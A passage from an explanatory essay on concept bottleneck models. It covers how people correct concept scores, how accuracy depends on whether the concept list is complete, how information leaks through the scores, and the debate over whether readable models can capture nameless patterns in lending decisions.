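ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The network g takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and scores how likely each concept on a list, such as black wings, is to be present. The function f, often a simple weighted sum, then predicts the species from these scores alone. If g wrongly gives black wings a high score, a person can correct the score and run f again. She can't follow how g detects black wings, but she can check the score by looking at the photograph.

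How much accuracy is lost depends on whether the list of concepts is complete. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pictures of two types of imaginary robot, with a known rule relating body parts to type. An ordinary network was 88% accurate. The table gives the accuracy of the basic concept model before and after a person with perfect knowledge corrects every concept.

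| Concepts | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The ones in the rule | 84.5 | 92.0 |
| A list that omits some foot types | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 53.6 |

The readable design beat the ordinary network when it had the right concepts and a person to correct them. It still did worse than the ordinary network, even after every correction, when some foot types were missing from its list of concepts, because a person can correct only the concepts on the list.

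Naming concepts can also help a model that works alone. In another test, models had to recognise valid Sudoku boards, passing uncertain ones to a person and classifying 99% of the rest correctly. The concept model, which first checked each row, column and block, could classify about 80% of the boards at that accuracy, compared with less than 3% for the ordinary network. Sudoku is unusually favourable because its rules supply a complete list of concepts.

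### What leaks through the scores

In the last row of the robot table, correct information made the model much worse. The cause is leakage, in which a concept score carries information that doesn't belong to the concept.

Suppose a bank's model uses transactions to score each customer for "irregular income". It gives 0.95 to customers with irregular income who also show some unnamed sign of trouble, and 0.75 to other customers with irregular income. Both scores mean "yes", so the concept looks accurate, but f can use the difference between them to predict default. Someone who confirms the concept by setting both scores to 1 removes this extra information.

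Skirzyński and colleagues checked for this by replacing each score with the model's own yes-or-no answer. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though no answer had changed, so the models had been relying on the exact scores.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage using mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A score Ĉ_i leaks information about the outcome Y if it is more informative than the true concept C_i:

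I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

A score can also leak information about other concepts. The usual cause is that engineers train both steps together, by minimising

λ · (error on the concepts) + (error on the outcome)

A small λ gives little weight to errors on the concepts. In one test, the outcome was positive if at least one of two concepts was present. With λ at 0.01, the score for one concept followed the outcome more closely than it followed the concept.

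Parisini and colleagues describe how this could harm a patient. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that doctors can see in a local biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. The model's score for tumour grade may also encode signs of spread. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. Some newer designs represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, which tends to increase leakage, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

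Engineers can largely prevent leakage by training f separately on the true concepts, but the model may be much less accurate as a result. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes models trained to identify 200 bird species using only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model with minimal leakage was 47.6% accurate, while one with 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3%.

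Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. When he trained the larger model to predict well after people had corrected all its concepts, it responded properly to corrections. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights matched those in the model with minimal leakage. He concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than a similar explanation from a poor one, and adds that an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain any model's predictions.

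That last claim conflates two kinds of incompleteness. A model without leakage may predict badly, but its concept scores fully account for its decision. When a model has 500 unnamed units, its decision may depend on something that no concept on the list covers. This hardly matters to a birdwatcher, but it would matter to a bank customer who could show that her income was regular and still not know why the bank refused her.

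### Real patterns without a name

A network may have found a regularity that is real but has no name, as Boge suspects could happen in science. Rudin argues that if a pattern is important enough to improve a black box's predictions, a readable model might find it too.

A readable model can plausibly capture many nameless categories, because it doesn't need a word for each group. If customers with old accounts and few recent applications default more often, a decision tree can split applicants by account age and then by recent applications. People can follow those two steps without a name for the resulting group. But a small tree could not capture a group whose boundary takes 166,751 inequalities to state.

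Comparing overall accuracy may not reveal the loss. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 applicants belong to such a group, and that 60 of them would default. The readable model approves all 100 and makes 40 correct decisions, while the network refuses them all and makes 60. The network's 20 additional correct decisions would raise overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which would be too small to notice given the two-point variation in the FICO results.

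A lender can look for such groups by training a network on old loan records and examining the cases where its predictions differ from the readable model's. Rudin accepts this use of a black box, which helps people study the data but doesn't make the decisions. If the network is right about most of those cases, the lender can try to describe them and add a rule. If nobody can describe them, using the network would avoid 60 defaults, but the lender would also refuse 40 people who would have repaid, and could not tell any of them why.
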